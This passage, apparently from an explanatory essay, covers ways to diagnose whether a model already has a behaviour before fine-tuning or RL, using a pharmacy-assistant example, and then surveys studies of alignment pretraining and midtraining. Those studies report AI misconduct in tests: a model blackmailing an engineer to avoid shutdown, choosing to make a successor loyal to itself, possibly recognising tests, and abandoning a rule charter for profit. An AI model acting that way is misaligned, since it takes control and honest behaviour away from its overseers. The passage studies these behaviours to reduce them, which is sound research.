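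The developer then measures full-solution support, which is how often the model already produces the complete behaviour without help. Qu estimates it with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, using the largest practical k. Someone should also read a sample of the successes, because lucky guesses would otherwise count as support.

Together, the two measurements suggest what to do:

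| Primitive coverage | Full-solution support | Classification | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the whole task |
| High | Low | Composition-limited | Examples of the whole task, easier tasks first, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | Teaching the missing skill through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or mid-training |
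| Low | High | Mismatch | Checking the tests and the breakdown |

A mismatch means the model succeeds at the whole task but fails at one of its supposed parts. The model may be solving the task another way or taking a shortcut, or the test of that part may be faulty. Qu suggests reading the successful attempts to find out which. The developer also has to decide before training what counts as high, and Qu has no principled method for choosing these thresholds.

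### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the pharmacy assistant should ask about a customer's kidney function before giving the dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The chain's developer splits this into three skills and gets these success rates, which are invented for illustration:

- recognising that the customer is asking about a dose: 0.98
- noticing that the customer hasn't mentioned their kidney function: 0.40
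- asking a follow-up question: 0.95

Primitive coverage is 0.40, so the developer should work on noticing the missing fact. More examples of well-phrased follow-up questions would do little good.

However, an average of 0.40 could describe two different cases. The model might notice the missing fact in 40% of attempts for every drug. If the three skills succeed independently, the complete behaviour would then occur in 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 37%, of attempts, and RL would have plenty of successes to reward. Or the model might always notice it for 40% of the drugs and never for the rest, probably because it never learned that those drugs depend on the kidneys. RL would then have no successes to reward for those drugs, so the developer should teach the model about them first. Repeating the test many times for each drug would distinguish the two cases. Qu defines both measurements separately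 for each problem, which makes the difference easier to see.

The tests should also include customers who have already described their kidney function, and drugs for which it doesn't matter. Otherwise an assistant that asked everyone about their kidneys would get a perfect score.

### Supplying the first few steps

Qu also proposes a handoff curve. The developer takes a correct solution, gives the model its first t steps and records how often the model finishes correctly. If H(t) is this success rate, then H(0) is the success rate without help, and the gap

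G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

is the improvement from supplying t steps. With the invented rates, and again assuming independence, the curve is

H(0) ≈ 0.37, H(1) = 0.38, H(2) = 0.95.

Telling the model that the customer is asking about a dose barely helps. Also telling it that the customer hasn't mentioned their kidneys raises success by 0.58, to 0.95, so the model's main difficulty is noticing that this information is missing.

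If H(0) had been 0.03 and the other values the same, the model could recognise a dosing question when asked to, but would rarely do so on its own in a conversation. Training on complete conversations would then help more than teaching it about more drugs.

A large gap can still be misleading, because the supplied steps may give away the answer. A model that reads "the customer hasn't mentioned their kidneys" could ask about them without knowing why they matter. Qu's experiments didn't include a handoff curve, so we don't know how well such a curve predicts training results.

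### What predicts success?

Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage adds any predictive power to full-solution support. Some models with high coverage learned nothing from RL and some with almost no coverage improved, but every model that improved had at least an occasional complete success. For now, primitive coverage seems more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting whether RL will work.

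Full-solution support has a stronger theoretical basis. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines "coverage" differently from Qu, as the probability a pretrained model gives to high-quality complete responses. It argues that this coverage is necessary and sufficient for both post-training and best-of-N, a method that generates N responses and keeps the best one, to succeed. The usual pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage.

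For example, suppose there are 100 questions, each with one correct answer. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 0.1. Model B gives 90 of them a probability of 0.9 and the last ten a probability of one in a billion. Model B has the lower average loss, 2.17 compared with 2.30. But with 100 attempts at each question, model A would almost certainly get every question right at least once, while model B would almost certainly never solve any of the last ten.

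The theory is also somewhat reassuring, because it implies that ordinary next-token training tends to improve coverage and that coverage generalises faster than the loss. But the result matters most for methods that select among a model's own responses, and less for SFT.

Accuracy after SFT can also mislead developers who are choosing a model for RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025), which Qu summarises, found that models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse after RL. Success over many attempts and loss on examples held back from training both predicted performance after RL much better.

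### Cheaper signs and their false results

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples of the behaviour in the prompt, is the quickest way to get some idea of what a model already has without running Qu's full set of tests. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so if the assistant then asks about kidney function when it should, it probably already has most of what it needs. It might only be copying the question from the examples, but the developer could check this by asking about a drug for which some other fact matters, such as the customer's weight. Failure is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails, as it did on Petrov and colleagues' counting task.

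With a little more work, the developer could train a probe on the base model's activations to predict whether a drug leaves the body through the kidneys. A high score might mean that the model represents this fact, or that the probe has memorised which drug names go with which answer. A control task helps to separate the two. The developer gives each drug a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 90% on the real property, a score of 85% on the random labels means its success is mostly memorisation, while a score of 55% means the activations probably do carry the fact. A low score on the real property isn't conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

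One can also fine-tune on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples and plot performance against the number used. If performance rises quickly and then levels off, the model is probably drawing on something it already has, though it could also have learned a shortcut. A slow, steady rise suggests that it is learning something new, but it may only be learning to apply skills it already had, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledged about their own curves. It also helps to plot performance separately for drugs that don't appear in the examples. If performance improves only on the drugs in the examples, the model is learning about them one at a time.

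The developer can also vary the LoRA's rank while keeping the data the same. If rank 1 and rank 64 fail equally badly, the update probably isn't too small, so the cause is more likely to be the data or something the model didn't learn in pretraining. If rank 64 does better, the model may have had to build a new skill, or the examples may contain a lot of detail to memorise. A low-rank LoRA may also just need more training, as Slocum and colleagues' rank-1 LoRA did, so each LoRA needs a suitable learning rate and enough training for a fair comparison.

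### Adding material before fine-tuning

If the tests suggest that a skill or concept is missing, developers can try to supply it before fine-tuning begins. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues shaped behaviour at this stage by building human preferences into pretraining. They used control sequences in the text to give the model context for undesirable material.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much exposure a skill needs in pretraining. They trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems, in which the same arithmetic could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only very short problems about another, in amounts that varied between models. All the models then received the same RL, half of it on the rare setting.

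When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve problems there. With 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the models had seen only two-operation problems in that setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training on problems similar to those used later in RL. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone. For the RL stage, they recommend problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves when given many, which fits Qu's emphasis on full-solution support. These were tiny models doing arithmetic, though, and an alignment concept may need much more or much less exposure.

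### Pretraining on stories about aligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* applied the same idea to alignment. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then added a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI chose the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other.

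The researchers tested the models on questions with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI itself. Some questions came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. Others came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
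|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The models with added documents about aligned AI did well even on the textbook questions, so they hadn't only memorised answers to particular scenarios. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that choosing at random would give, so this model may have had no clear prediction of what an AI assistant would do, rather than a tendency to misbehave.

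The researchers then gave all the models identical SFT and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had seen documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Post-training alone had not closed the gap. But the safety examples in post-training were mostly about harmful requests and toxic text, not deception or seeking power, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on the right examples would have worked as well as the pretraining documents.

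The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, though not as aligned as the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The researchers suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour. If so, the documents helped more by teaching the model about the choice than by showing an AI taking a particular option.

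Lack of exposure can't fully explain this, because the filtered base model was trained on little text about AI in such situations and still did better than the unfiltered one. The explanation would otherwise fit fairly well, since a model has to represent a kind of misconduct before training can teach it to avoid it.

### OpenAI's attempt to repeat the result

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on 340 million about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

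On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar results, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without those documents. In tests where the model used software tools, all three had similar average scores.

The chat results resemble the surprising result in *Alignment Pretraining*. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model. They also note that the models may just have become better at recognising tests, and that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. The large improvement on two-choice questions did not carry over to the situations that matter most.

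### Training on a written specification

Developers can also use documents to describe the character they want before they train a model to show it. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a base model on documents about this constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. In a fictional test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written about blackmail.

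Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier Claude models misbehaved in such tests because their safety training had covered mostly chat, with almost no tool use, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. A test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to that one character. Other developers could check for the same problem by changing the name in their own tests.

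The same work also shows that better SFT data can greatly reduce misalignment without any new pretraining documents. About 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of examples in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, but never faced one itself, lowered it to about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 must already have had most of the concepts it needed, but the first set of examples did not elicit them.

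Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through RL in a smaller Claude model. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the two studies used different documents and different kinds of RL. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks designed to make the model harmless, while OpenAI used mathematics, coding and reasoning. A fair replication would give both sets of documents to the same model and then use both kinds of RL.

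### A few conflicting examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) looked for conditions under which such documents stop working. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers that maximise profit. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

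When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents had determined which motive each model followed when the fine-tuning data fit both. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

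The 164 examples, at most 80,000 tokens, could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished the two motives, and they all favoured profit. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. The model could still describe the charter and said that it preferred following rules, so it hadn't lost the material. Developers who test only what a model says about its values would miss the change.

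Rules that appeared only in the documents were also hard to install. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Descriptions of a rule therefore seem to be a poor substitute for examples of it, although Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and companies may have better unpublished methods.

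### What the remedies cost

Full pretraining is expensive even for small models. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The run with aligned AI documents used 5.5 billion synthetic tokens. At the $4 per million tokens that Slocum and colleagues paid, generating them would cost another $22,000.

Adding the documents late is far cheaper. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These tokens are less than 0.2% of the original training, so training on them might take around 40 chip-hours and cost around $100, plus $2,000 for the documents. In one comparison after post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Average scores on general ability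 tests fell by about 2 percentage points with late documents and 4 with documents throughout.

Fine-tuning alone may fill some gaps easily. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, models that had only been denied documents caught up at predicting medical papers about as easily at every size tested. Active suppression during pretraining multiplied the tokens needed by 3 in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, and by 20 in the largest. A subject that pretraining merely left out may therefore be much easier to add than one that it trained the model to avoid.

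The pharmacy chain could afford the late approach with an open model. It could train the model on documents about kidney function and the drugs whose doses depend on it, then fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant asks before giving a dose. But it should check those conversations first. If they came from real transcripts, and in 2% of them a busy pharmacist gave the dose without asking, the assistant might learn to do the same.
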